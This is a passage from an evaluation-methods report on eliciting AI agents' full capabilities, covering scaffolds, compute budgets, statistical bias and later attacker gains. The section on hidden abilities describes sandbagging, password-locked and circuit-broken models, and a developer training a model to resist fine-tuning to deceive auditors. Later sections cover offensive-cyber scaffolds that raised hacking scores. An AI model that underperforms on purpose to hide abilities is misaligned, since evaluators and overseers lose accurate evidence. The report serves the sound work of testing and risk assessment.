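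The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the institute, published its own advice in July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network recommends dividing the tasks into three sets that don't overlap. Testers explore by hand on two to five tasks, tune the setup on 70 to 80% of the tasks, and use the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. The advice formally excludes tests of agents, although the network says many of its practices apply to them.

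That division works poorly for agent tests. With 50 tasks, it leaves 10 to 15 for the final score. If the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, a score based on 12 tasks has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. METR instead keeps the development set small, which makes more sense when runs are long enough for testers to learn a lot from each one. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb.

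### Models that hide an ability

A model might also do badly on a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. To check for this problem, METR recommends, but doesn't require, that testers try their whole elicitation procedure on a password-locked model. This is a model trained to act as if it were weaker unless the prompt contains a certain password. If the procedure works, the lock shouldn't lower the final score.

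*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes two ways to build a model that hides an ability. The first is password locking, which trains the model to answer correctly with the password and incorrectly without it. The second adds circuit breaking, which also trains the model's internal activity to differ when the password is missing and should make the ability harder to bring out. Testers can't use the password, since anyone who knew it would have no need for elicitation. They can instead write the opening of the model's answer and let the model continue, which takes no training and recovers part of the hidden ability.

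In *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, fine-tuning brought out models' hidden abilities, but steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activity, did not. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) build on this study in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Instead of adding a fixed direction, they set one coordinate of the activity close to its value when the model answers honestly. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered between 94 and 101% of the gap between hidden and honest performance, as much as fine-tuning did.

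Le and colleagues found that accuracy stays low until the coordinate being adjusted gets close to the value it has when the model answers honestly, and then the ability returns. A smaller change therefore often does nothing, which would explain why steering fails. The method also depends on how the model came to hide the ability. A direction they found with school science questions also released hazardous knowledge that the model was withholding, but models that learned to sandbag through prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each needed a different direction.

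These experiments make it plausible that testers who use only prompts and scaffolds will miss some of an agent's abilities, but they are weaker evidence that fine-tuning finds every ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) warns that naturally hidden abilities may work differently inside the model, and that password locks test only for abilities that some prompt could reach. A developer determined to deceive auditors could also train a model to resist fine-tuning.

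### Picking the best of several scaffolds

The more scaffolds testers try, the more luck inflates their best score. Suppose they write five, and the model has a 50% chance of solving any task with each one. They run each scaffold once on 50 tasks, with independent results, and report the best score.

Each scaffold solves 25 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5 tasks (7.1 percentage points). Let F(k) be the probability that one scaffold solves k tasks or fewer. The best of the five solves k or fewer only if all five do, which has probability F(k)⁵. For k = 28, F(k) is 0.839 and F(k)⁵ is 0.415, so there is a 58% chance that at least one scaffold solves 29 tasks or more.

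The best score averages 29.1 tasks, or 58.2%, which is the sum of 1 − F(k)⁵ over all k from 0 to 49. A normal approximation gives the same percentage, since the highest of five draws lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, and 50 + 1.163 × 7.07 = 58.2.

Using the best score from five scaffolds could easily change a decision. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored 55% or more, a model with a true success rate of 50% with every scaffold would trigger them about three times in four.

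The remedy is to run the winning scaffold on new tasks that played no part in choosing it. Its expected score there is 50%. It would still score 55% or more by luck about 24% of the time with 50 new tasks, and about 9% of the time with 200. Rerunning the winner on the old tasks removes the luck of the original run, but it doesn't help if the testers have fitted the scaffold to those tasks.

The bias is usually smaller in practice, because a model nearly always solves some tasks and nearly always fails others. If the scaffolds really differ, the one with the highest score is probably better than average, but that score still tends to overstate its performance.

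In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to improve the scaffolds of other agents. The models could see overall scores on a validation set while they worked, but never the test tasks. As expected, the best validation score in most runs was higher than the test score of the scaffold the model submitted. The researchers caution that the two sets of tasks might also differ in difficulty.

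### Scaffolds improved by AI models

If AI models could improve scaffolds reliably, strong elicitation would need far less human labour. Lehmann and Vahdati tested this on ARC-AGI-3. Starting from a minimal code repository, a model used OpenCode to write a scaffold that it would use to play the games. It played five development games, received its code, transcripts, scores and costs, and had two chances to revise the scaffold. Lehmann and Vahdati repeated this process three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort.

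The researchers ran all 81 versions on the five development games and on 20 others that had given the models no feedback, for 2,025 evaluations in total. The average score rose by 8.42 points from the first version to the last on the development games, but by only 2.80 on the unseen ones. The 95% interval for the change on the unseen games runs from a loss of 1.44 points to a gain of 7.35. On those games, 15 of the 27 scaffolds improved and 12 got worse.

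Scores for individual scaffolds could change a lot in either direction. One version of GPT-5.6 Sol's scaffold rose from 29.2 to 53.6 on the unseen games after the model changed how it managed memory and limited its actions. Another fell from 44.0 to 22.0 after the model replaced a continuing conversation with separate calls and a short memory. Many of the smaller score changes could be noise, since ten evaluations of one unchanged scaffold had a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

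The models could keep an old version, but none did. If each had kept whichever of its three versions scored best on the development games, the average gain on the unseen games would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68, and only five scaffolds would have got worse. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a proper test.

The comparison with human-guided scaffolds such as Tycho is more worrying for assessors. With Claude Opus 5 at the same reasoning setting, the self-built scaffolds averaged 40 on the 20 unseen games, while Tycho reached 100 on every public game. Tycho also makes hundreds of model calls per game, compared with 14 to 18 for the Opus scaffolds, so human guidance isn't the only difference. Still, testers who relied on automatic improvement alone would have fallen far short of the best known result. They would have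 come much closer with a stronger model, since the scaffolds GPT-6 Astra built for itself scored between 92.6 and 97.6.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, found that letting models improve a scaffold brought no gain on unseen command-line tasks. The models improved the scaffold on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The researchers used ten more tasks to choose the best version and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score across three models was 63.2% both before and after. In a separate comparison on all 89 tasks, letting the model make five independent attempts and choose the best raised the average from 68.2% to 72.3%. Using a similar budget to improve the scaffold gave 67.4%.

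Wang, Zhu and colleagues got quite different results on ARC-AGI-3 than on Terminal-Bench. When Claude Opus 4.8 could change its memory, skills and tools while it played a game, its score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. The agent adapts to one game at a time, so this doesn't produce a scaffold that works elsewhere, but an attacker with a single target may not need one. They suggest that a command line is enough for most of the solvable Terminal-Bench tasks, whereas specialised tools help in unfamiliar games.

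### The cost of testing many scaffolds

Agent tests are expensive even with few scaffolds. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that the leaderboard has only two scaffolds per benchmark, and that the median cost of running one agent on eight of the benchmarks is about $800. At that price, testing one model in ten scaffolds, three times each, would cost about $24,000, excluding labor.

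Repeating evaluations costs even more. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost to roughly $320,000. Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment cost at least $18,129 on a single benchmark, and they estimate that evaluating every version ten times would have cost about $145,000.

Universities, journalists and small evaluators can rarely pay such sums. The sums are minor for a developer that has spent $50 million or more on training a model, so cost is a much weaker excuse for developers. The most expensive agent is also not always the strongest. On GAIA, one agent on the leaderboard cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%.

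Testers can also save money by comparing scaffolds only on tasks that agents have solved 30 to 70% of the time in the past. This cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and largely preserves the ranking of agents. The final score still has to cover easy and hard tasks.

### Scores that reflect the testers' effort

One fair criticism of strong elicitation is that the score depends on the testers as well as the model, and the testers' effect can be large. In an experiment by Ursekar and colleagues, an agent with a deliberately simple scaffold scored 34% on OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents. With the agent's own model unchanged, it scored about 76% after Claude Opus 5 improved the scaffold in OpenCode, and about 39% after GPT-5.6 Terra did so in Codex.

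Two teams of unequal skill could get different results from the same model. This makes the score a poor measure of the model alone, but an assessor worried about misuse wants to know what a skilled effort can achieve. The testers therefore need to state how much effort they made and what methods they used. METR also asks them to run their whole procedure on a well-known model first and check that its score matches reasonable expectations, which should expose a weak team.

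### Comparing models over time

Strong elicitation also makes it harder to track progress. If evaluators test each new model with the best scaffold available at the time, gains in scores reflect both better models and better scaffolds. To address this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says grading should always be the same for every model, but the prompts and settings used to produce answers may differ when the aim is to see each model at its best, since a score from a poorly suited prompt is weak evidence of a model's ability.

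Testers could rerun older models with the new methods, although this adds to the cost and works only while those models remain available. Without reruns, gains from better elicitation can look like gains from better models. For example, OpenAI's scores on ARC-AGI-3 tripled after it changed the two settings, with no new model.

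## How much computation the agent may spend

Two teams that run the same model in the same scaffold can report different scores because one of them let the agent work longer. The budget can also change which scaffold scores higher. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks with several strategies. In one, the model writes several independent solutions, and a task counts as solved if any of them passes. In another, it writes a solution, reads the feedback and revises. With 1,000 tokens, the independent solutions scored 80.0% and the revising loop 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, the revising loop scored 93.3% and the independent solutions 77.8%. These gaps amount to only about three tasks and two tasks, but one would expect a reversal, since a loop needs some budget left over to read feedback and try again.

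### The capability curve

A capability curve plots an agent's score against its budget. In the notation used earlier, it is S(m, s, b) with the model m and scaffold s fixed while the budget b varies. *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argues that evaluators should report this curve instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score there is only a lower bound on what the agent can score.

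*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) builds each curve of score against token budget from one set of long runs, much as METR did for Claude Code and Codex. It records how many tokens each successful run had used when it first succeeded. If four runs out of ten succeed, after 0.4, 0.9, 3 and 20 million tokens, the score is 20% at 1 million tokens, 30% at 10 million and 40% at 50 million.

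The early part of a long run may understate what an agent could do with a small budget, according to a July 2026 METR note on measures of agent ability. An agent that knows it has 1 million tokens may work differently from one that expects 50 million. METR thinks testers should ideally tell agents their budget and how they will be scored, though it doesn't know how much difference this makes.

### One long attempt or many short ones

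An agent with 50 million tokens can spend them on one long attempt or on 25 attempts of 2 million each. METR's note treats running several attempts and keeping the best as a scaffold strategy.

If each short attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. But the extra attempts only help if someone can recognise the successful one. Running the tests will identify a working bug fix. If nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, choosing one of the 25 at random still gives a 5% chance of success.

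The gain also depends on how the 5% success rate is spread across tasks. If the model has a 10% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, 25 attempts would solve about 46% of all tasks. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, extra attempts add nothing.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect with six models in a ReAct scaffold. They compared one long run with ten runs that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. HealthBench grades answers to medical questions, Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge, and FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems. These are the averages across models:

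| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Ten runs pull ahead at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

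The first two benchmarks are question-answering tests without tools, so a short attempt can be complete. In the other three, the agent has to work step by step, and a tenth of the budget often isn't enough unless the total is at least several million tokens. Newer models also gain less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse with ten runs than with one, although that test had only 12 problems.

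Splitting a fixed token budget into a few sessions can work better than using one long session or many short ones. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave Kimi K2.7 a total of 100 million tokens for a shape-packing puzzle that has many solutions of different quality. They rated the results with Elo, the chess rating system. Three equal sessions scored 264 points above one long session and 355 above ten short ones, which correspond to winning about 82% and 89% of direct comparisons.

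Liu and colleagues explain this by comparing a single agent session with independent attempts. The best of ten independent attempts has 10 to 1 odds of beating a single fresh one, which equals 400 Elo points, so independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget. A single session gains faster than this at first and more slowly later, so they recommend starting a new session when the gain drops below that rate, which happened at 38 million tokens on this puzzle. Their formula divides the budget by that number and rounds down, which gives two sessions, although they report its prediction as three. The experiment is good evidence for splitting the budget on this puzzle, but weaker evidence for the formula.

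Results differ again in competitive programming, where *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found that refining one answer beat generating separate answers at every token budget, and that combining the two worked best.

### The AI Security Institute's budget studies

Some of the clearest evidence that small budgets lead to underestimates of ability comes from cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests in which the institute and the security company Irregular each ran models from November 2025 and earlier on their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both had a way to keep long histories within the context window.

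Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain takes twice as many additional tokens as the one before. Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and that it can't say how much of the effect comes from the scaffold and how much from the model. But because it used the same type of scaffold for all the models, the difference between old and new ones probably comes from the models themselves.

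The July study extended this work to public benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the software tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues, who report much of the same work in detail, seem to find much smaller gains. Going from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 percentage points on Terminal-Bench, and going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-bench Pro.

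The results are compatible because the second pair of figures starts at the top of the range that published tests already use, after most of the gain has happened. The Terminal-Bench gain of 1.3 points is also not negligible, because it came from a small increase in budget. It is equivalent to about 9 points per tenfold increase, compared with about 1 point for SWE-bench Pro.

Small budgets limit agents most on long tasks. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it with the time it takes a skilled person. The tokens grew as a power of human time, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes people ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Tasks vary a lot around that trend. No model completed one simulated network exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget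 below 30 million tokens.

A cap on tokens shortens the measured time horizon. At the frontier, the horizon for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over time for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the longest task in the suite took experts 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is an extrapolation. AISI also wrote in May that success rates without the 2.5-million cap were too high for it to calculate time horizons. The July estimates use a different statistical fit, which can produce a number where the older method couldn't, but it doesn't make up for the lack of long tasks. The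 horizon clearly grows with the budget, but the sevenfold increase is a rough estimate.

### Where extra computation doesn't help

On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code, and little when feedback is weak or absent.

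The 28-point gain from ten shorter runs on HealthBench seems to contradict this, but that comparison credited the answer the grader scored highest, and a patient would have no grader to identify it. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in a run, results fell most on HealthBench, because the models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

Feedback also mattered on Humanity's Last Exam, where letting models submit again raised their score by 25.2 points if they were told whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points if they weren't. Testers should therefore reveal correctness only if the agent could find it out in real use, because the curve would otherwise include gains from feedback that the agent wouldn't have.

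Some agents also stop making progress long before they run out of tokens. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-bench Pro, at least 92% of the unsolved runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. A larger budget wouldn't have changed those runs, but a scaffold that pushed the model to try a new approach might have. A flat curve therefore shows only the limit of the model in that scaffold. The same applies to METR's finding that Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing in Claude Code from 32 million tokens.

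A scaffold can also use extra tokens badly. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested small Qwen models in a two-stage scaffold with a separate planner. The scaffold used far more tokens than a single agent and solved fewer tasks. Generating more candidate plans recovered part of this loss, but token use rose faster than the success rate.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that extra tokens eventually stopped helping models from every release period, but that the largest useful token budget grew over time. A budget that was large enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's, so testers need to check again with each new model.

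### Comparing scaffolds at matched cost

A fair comparison gives each scaffold the same resources at several budgets. Token counts are a poor way to match those resources, as the doubtful 40-fold difference between Goose and OpenCode showed. In at least one of Liu and colleagues' Kimi Code sessions, only about 3 million of 100 million tokens were uncached. The rest were repeated text that the provider had already processed. A scaffold that sends short, fresh prompts would seem to use far less computation if testers counted every token, but the difference would be much smaller if they counted only uncached ones.

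Liu and colleagues compared Kimi Code with AdaEvolve, a specialised scaffold that repeatedly asks a model to modify candidate solutions and keeps a population of them. AdaEvolve led by more than 300 Elo points at around 100,000 uncached tokens. Kimi Code caught up after about 1 million, and the two were within about 20 points of each other when both were last measured. A comparison that ended at 100,000 tokens would have greatly overstated AdaEvolve's advantage over a long run.

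Money is usually a better common unit than token counts, because prices reflect the difference between cached and new text. METR recommends including every cost, such as the computing time for any experiments the agent runs.

Testers can then check whether each curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues take the gain over the last doubling of the budget, convert it to a gain per tenfold increase, and treat the curve as flat if the result is below 1 percentage point. A score that rises from 60.0% at 5 million tokens to 60.2% at 10 million gives 0.2 / log₁₀ 2, or about 0.7, so the curve counts as flat. If the score rises to 61.0% instead, the result is 3.3 and the curve counts as rising. Luck can change the outcome, because with five runs on each of Terminal-Bench's 86 tasks, two extra successes during the last doubling are enough to make a curve count as rising.

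METR's note lists several ways to summarise the result. If the curve is flat, the score at one reasonable budget is enough. If it is still rising, testers can report how much each increase in spending adds to the score, or how much an agent must spend to reach a chosen score. The required spending is useful for a safeguard threshold because it shows the cost of crossing it. McFadyen and colleagues add that the low end of the curve matters for misuse by people with little money, and the high end for misuse by well-funded groups.

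Most published results don't give the limits on computation that readers need to interpret them. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources, including developers' reports and leaderboards, and found that 69% gave no token budget and 77% gave no time limit.

A low, fixed budget can still make sense for comparing models over time. AISI kept its 2.5-million-token cap and simple scaffold for this purpose, while acknowledging that they understate what the models can do. Low budgets are also much cheaper. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation made five runs on each of 107 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, or up to 27 billion tokens per model. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would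 solve, so low-budget runs can't replace the full evaluation for measuring the most a model can do.

Testers can also save money on expensive runs with a tool from AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), which stops testing where estimates are already precise or stable and continues where they are still uncertain.

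## What others may later build around the same model

Testers usually have a few weeks with a model, but the decision that follows can stand for years. During that time, other people can build scaffolds that the testers never tried. This is the main argument for strong elicitation before a release, even if most users will only ever run the production scaffold. It has four premises:

1. The decision outlasts the test.
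2. Outsiders may find better scaffolds than the testers did.
3. Better scaffolds materially raise the model's dangerous abilities.
4. Nobody can easily undo the release.

How well these premises hold depends on who has the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which anyone needs to run it. A developer can publish the weights, or keep them and serve the model over the internet. Someone can also steal weights the developer meant to keep.

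### How long the decision lasts

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, so the test has to hold up against every scaffold that anyone builds afterwards. The danger lessens when stronger open models appear, because attackers will move to them.

A developer that serves the model can start with a small group of users, and can later add filters, ban accounts or withdraw the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a restricted rollout instead of a general release because it was so much better than its predecessors at turning software flaws into working attacks.

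A decision to serve a model therefore only has to hold until the next review, but that review may come late. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) points out that current safety frameworks schedule new assessments around training events. If the scaffold changes but the model isn't retrained, the change can go unexamined.

If a model is stolen, a decision the developer could have reversed becomes permanent, because the developer can't withdraw the stolen copy. Fewer people will work on scaffolds for a stolen model than for an open one, but the thieves can still use whatever others publish. In its example protocol from March 2024, METR lists possessing the weights as an action that needs its own capability threshold, because of the risk of theft.

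### Cases of later gains

In June 2024, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, reported a case involving Meta's benchmark CyberSecEval 2, which includes tests of whether a model can trigger memory bugs in small programs. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the buffer overflow tests and 0.16 on a harder set called advanced memory corruption. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt this area of security.

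Glazunov and Brand (2024) noticed that the benchmark required a bare answer and left the model no room to reason. Their scaffold, Naptime, allowed up to 16 steps, provided tools for reading code, running scripts and debugging, and checked each solution automatically. They also ran the original prompt again, so that both setups had the same number of tries. These are GPT-4 Turbo's scores:

| Test | Original prompt, 1 try | Original prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 20 tries |
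|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory corruption, easy loophole removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Both setups use an improved crash detector in the two memory corruption rows, so the original prompt scores higher there than in Meta's paper. Naptime greatly improved scores on buffer overflows with a single attempt, but it helped little on memory corruption until the model had many attempts.

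The gains also depended on the model. After 20 tries on buffer overflows, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 in Naptime and 0.19 with the original prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 in Naptime, then up to 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added a sentence that stated the goal. They had initially underestimated Gemini 1.5 Flash, even though they had set out to correct an underestimate.

*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), by Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, describes a similar case. Their agents solved 95% of the tasks in InterCode-CTF, a set of capture-the-flag tasks at high-school level. Earlier groups had reported 29%, 40% and 72%.

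Those four figures aren't directly comparable. The 29% came from Gemini 1.0 and the 40% from GPT-4, while Palisade's best agent used GPT-4o to act and o1-preview to plan. Palisade also excluded 15 of the 100 tasks, mostly because they needed online resources that were no longer available. If the agent that scored 72% solved none of those 15, it solved 85% of the rest.

Palisade's own tests with a single model give a better comparison. With the benchmark's original scaffold and ten attempts per task, GPT-4o solved 43 of 85 tasks. With Palisade's scaffold and five attempts, it solved 79. The scaffold was a ReAct loop with a planning step, more turns, more tools and a fixed output format. Removing any one of these features from the best agent reduced the number of tasks it solved by three to eight, so no single feature explains the gain.

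The model may have seen some of the answers in training. Turtayev and colleagues asked an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, and it got nine right, though seven of those looked easy to guess. Memorized answers could have raised the scores with both scaffolds, so they probably explain little of the difference between them.

### Contests for outside teams

Palisade then invited outsiders to compete. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report on AI tracks at two hacking contests in March 2025, with total prizes of $7,500. The first had 20 challenges over 48 hours. Palisade chose their difficulty so that its own ReAct agent would solve about half. The second was a large annual contest with 62 challenges, which were more varied.

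| Agent | First contest (20 challenges) | Second contest (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI, an outside team | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code, run by Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| ReAct with planning, run by Palisade | 14 | 2 |

An assessor who relied on Palisade's own ReAct agent would have reported that AI could solve 2 of the 62 challenges, a tenth as many as CAI solved. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade's scaffold wasn't designed to do. The contests compared whole agents, so differences between the underlying models may explain part of the gap.

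More work on a scaffold didn't always produce a better score. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on theirs, while another entrant spent 17 hours adapting existing scaffolds. Both solved 19 challenges in the first contest, though the challenges were probably too easy to separate the best agents.

Petrov and Volkov recommend prizes of this kind as a cheap addition to in-house testing. A developer willing to give outsiders early access could run such a contest before a release. Attracting specialists may be hard, because Palisade invited nine startups that work on offensive AI and none accepted. Another startup, CAI, entered on its own initiative.

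### Scaffolds written by later models

Outsiders may also have stronger models to help them than the testers had. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked stronger models to write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini without changing its weights. The tasks were 3,900 questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want, and the stronger models could try out their scaffolds on a 5% sample of them. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

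Much of this gain came from moving work from the small model into ordinary code. On one of the four benchmarks, the scaffolds turned the questions into rules that a program could follow. The result is therefore poor evidence that GPT-5.4-mini had a hidden ability. Whether the model or the code does the work matters less when assessing misuse, since an attacker cares whether the whole system works.

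An attacker with access to the stronger model could often use it directly, but a scaffold for an older open model might be more useful if the stronger model refuses harmful requests or costs too much to run. Someone who releases open weights in 2026 would have to consider scaffolds that models from 2028 could write.

*Self-Harness* (2026) reports that an automated process raised scores by revising the scaffold, without a stronger helper or any change in the model, the tools or the budget. The process studies failed runs, revises the scaffold and rejects changes that make results worse. Scores on unseen tasks rose for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The largest gain was for GLM-5 on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, from 44.4% to 85.0%. But Wang, Zhu and colleagues found no average gain from a similar process on unseen command-line tasks, so an assessor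 can't assume that automatic revision will help.

### What an attacker can change

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with an open model and very little money. They ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder in an existing scaffold, with a budget of eight hours on one high-end graphics processor. They assumed the attacker had no stronger model or outside data and could learn only from the agent's own attempts.

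The attacker in their study can make five kinds of change:

- allow more attempts at each task
- allow more steps in each attempt
- have the model rewrite its prompt after a failure
- have the model redesign the agent's workflow
- fine-tune the model on its own successful attempts

With the small budget, the best of these changes raised the success rate on 36 unseen InterCode-CTF tasks by more than 40% relative to the starting agent.

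Only fine-tuning requires the weights or a fine-tuning service from the developer. Customers of a served model can make the other four changes, so outsiders can find better scaffolds for served models as well as open ones. But the developer of a served model can see how customers use it and cut them off. With open or stolen weights, an attacker can also train away the model's refusals without anyone seeing.

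The danger also depends on the type of ability. Wei and colleagues argue that hacking is unusually easy to improve because an attacker can tell at once whether an attempt worked, and success can pay well. Repeated attempts help less against a live system that locks accounts after several failures, and probably also where feedback is slow or ambiguous. Most published cases of large gains in a dangerous ability come from hacking benchmarks, so they are much weaker evidence of large gains in, say, biology.

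High scores on these benchmarks don't necessarily mean that a model is dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought their tools would have to improve substantially before they affected security researchers' daily work, because much of that work is finding the right place to look.

### Testers as stand-ins for attackers

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when testing can put a limit on the risk from misuse. A developer can't test its future attackers, so it uses a team of testers to stand in for them. If the team is at least as capable as the attackers, its best result is an upper limit on what the attackers could achieve with the model. But that result is only a lower bound on what the model could do if used as skillfully as possible.

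Suppose the developer is worried about terrorists who act alone. A team of 100 full-time contractors would outnumber all the likely attackers combined, and each contractor would probably be more skilled. If this team fails to get dangerous help from the model, it's reasonable to expect the terrorists to fail too. The comparison is mainly about labour and skill, so outsiders can examine it.

This works for a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. Open-weight models don't meet that condition, because researchers everywhere can keep improving the scaffolds and fine-tuning methods. Redwood Research doubts that a developer can assemble a team to stand in for the whole machine learning research community.

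Redwood Research gives two remedies. The developer can forecast how much the model's abilities will improve and allow for it. It can also repeat the tests as methods improve, treating each interval between tests as a short, fixed deployment. Suppose a developer tests a served model every four months, and someone publishes a much better scaffold one month after a test. The developer might not know about the danger for three months, but it could then restrict the model. With this schedule, the developer's forecast only has to cover four months of improvement.

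Repeated testing protects people only if the developer still controls the weights. If an open model is retested and found to be dangerous, the public can be warned, but no one can recall the copies. The developer therefore has to rely almost entirely on forecasting what others will build around the model, over a period with no clear end.

The substitution is also harder when the attackers are strong. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers need an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to fine-tune it. Attackers who obtain the weights have much the same advantages. Testers can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a government with large resources, and they can't easily find out what such a government can do.

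### What should trigger another test

Repeated testing requires a rule for when to test again, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that this rule should take account of changes to the scaffold. They start with a model whose weights are fixed. If it can never score above B in any scaffold and scores V₀ in its first, all later gains together can't exceed B − V₀, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero.

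This is little help in predicting the next few improvements. If the first scaffold scores 45% and the ceiling is 80%, the next one could add 1 point or 30. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use it to check repairs it couldn't check before. Its abilities would jump without any further training of the model.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that a fixed model has a ceiling and that rewriting the scaffold can expand what the model reaches. They propose adding capabilities to the scaffold one at a time and measuring the gains, but they haven't run this experiment. Their practical suggestion doesn't depend much on the theory, since the Naptime and InterCode results show that a new scaffold can raise a fixed model's score substantially.

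### How underestimation delays a warning

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, provide a formal model of how weak tests delay a warning. They place danger on a single scale. An AI system has a true level y, which testers can't see, and the estimate ŷ is the highest level that the tests reveal. A function r describes how sensitive the tests are at each level. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level x, where x is below y, is

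P(ŷ ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this becomes e^(−k(y − x)). Once the true level is d above a danger threshold, the chance that the tests have revealed the crossing is 1 − e^(−kd). With d = 1, that chance is 86% for k = 2 and 39% for k = 0.5. Away from the bottom of the scale, the estimate falls short of the true level by about 1/k on average, which is 0.5 for k = 2 and 2 for k = 0.5.

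Bova and colleagues give an example in which danger rises by one unit per time step, from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. The more sensitive tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average, and tests with a quarter of the sensitivity take 1.5 steps. These averages exclude cases in which the tests never detect the crossing, which happens just under 10% of the time with the less sensitive tests.

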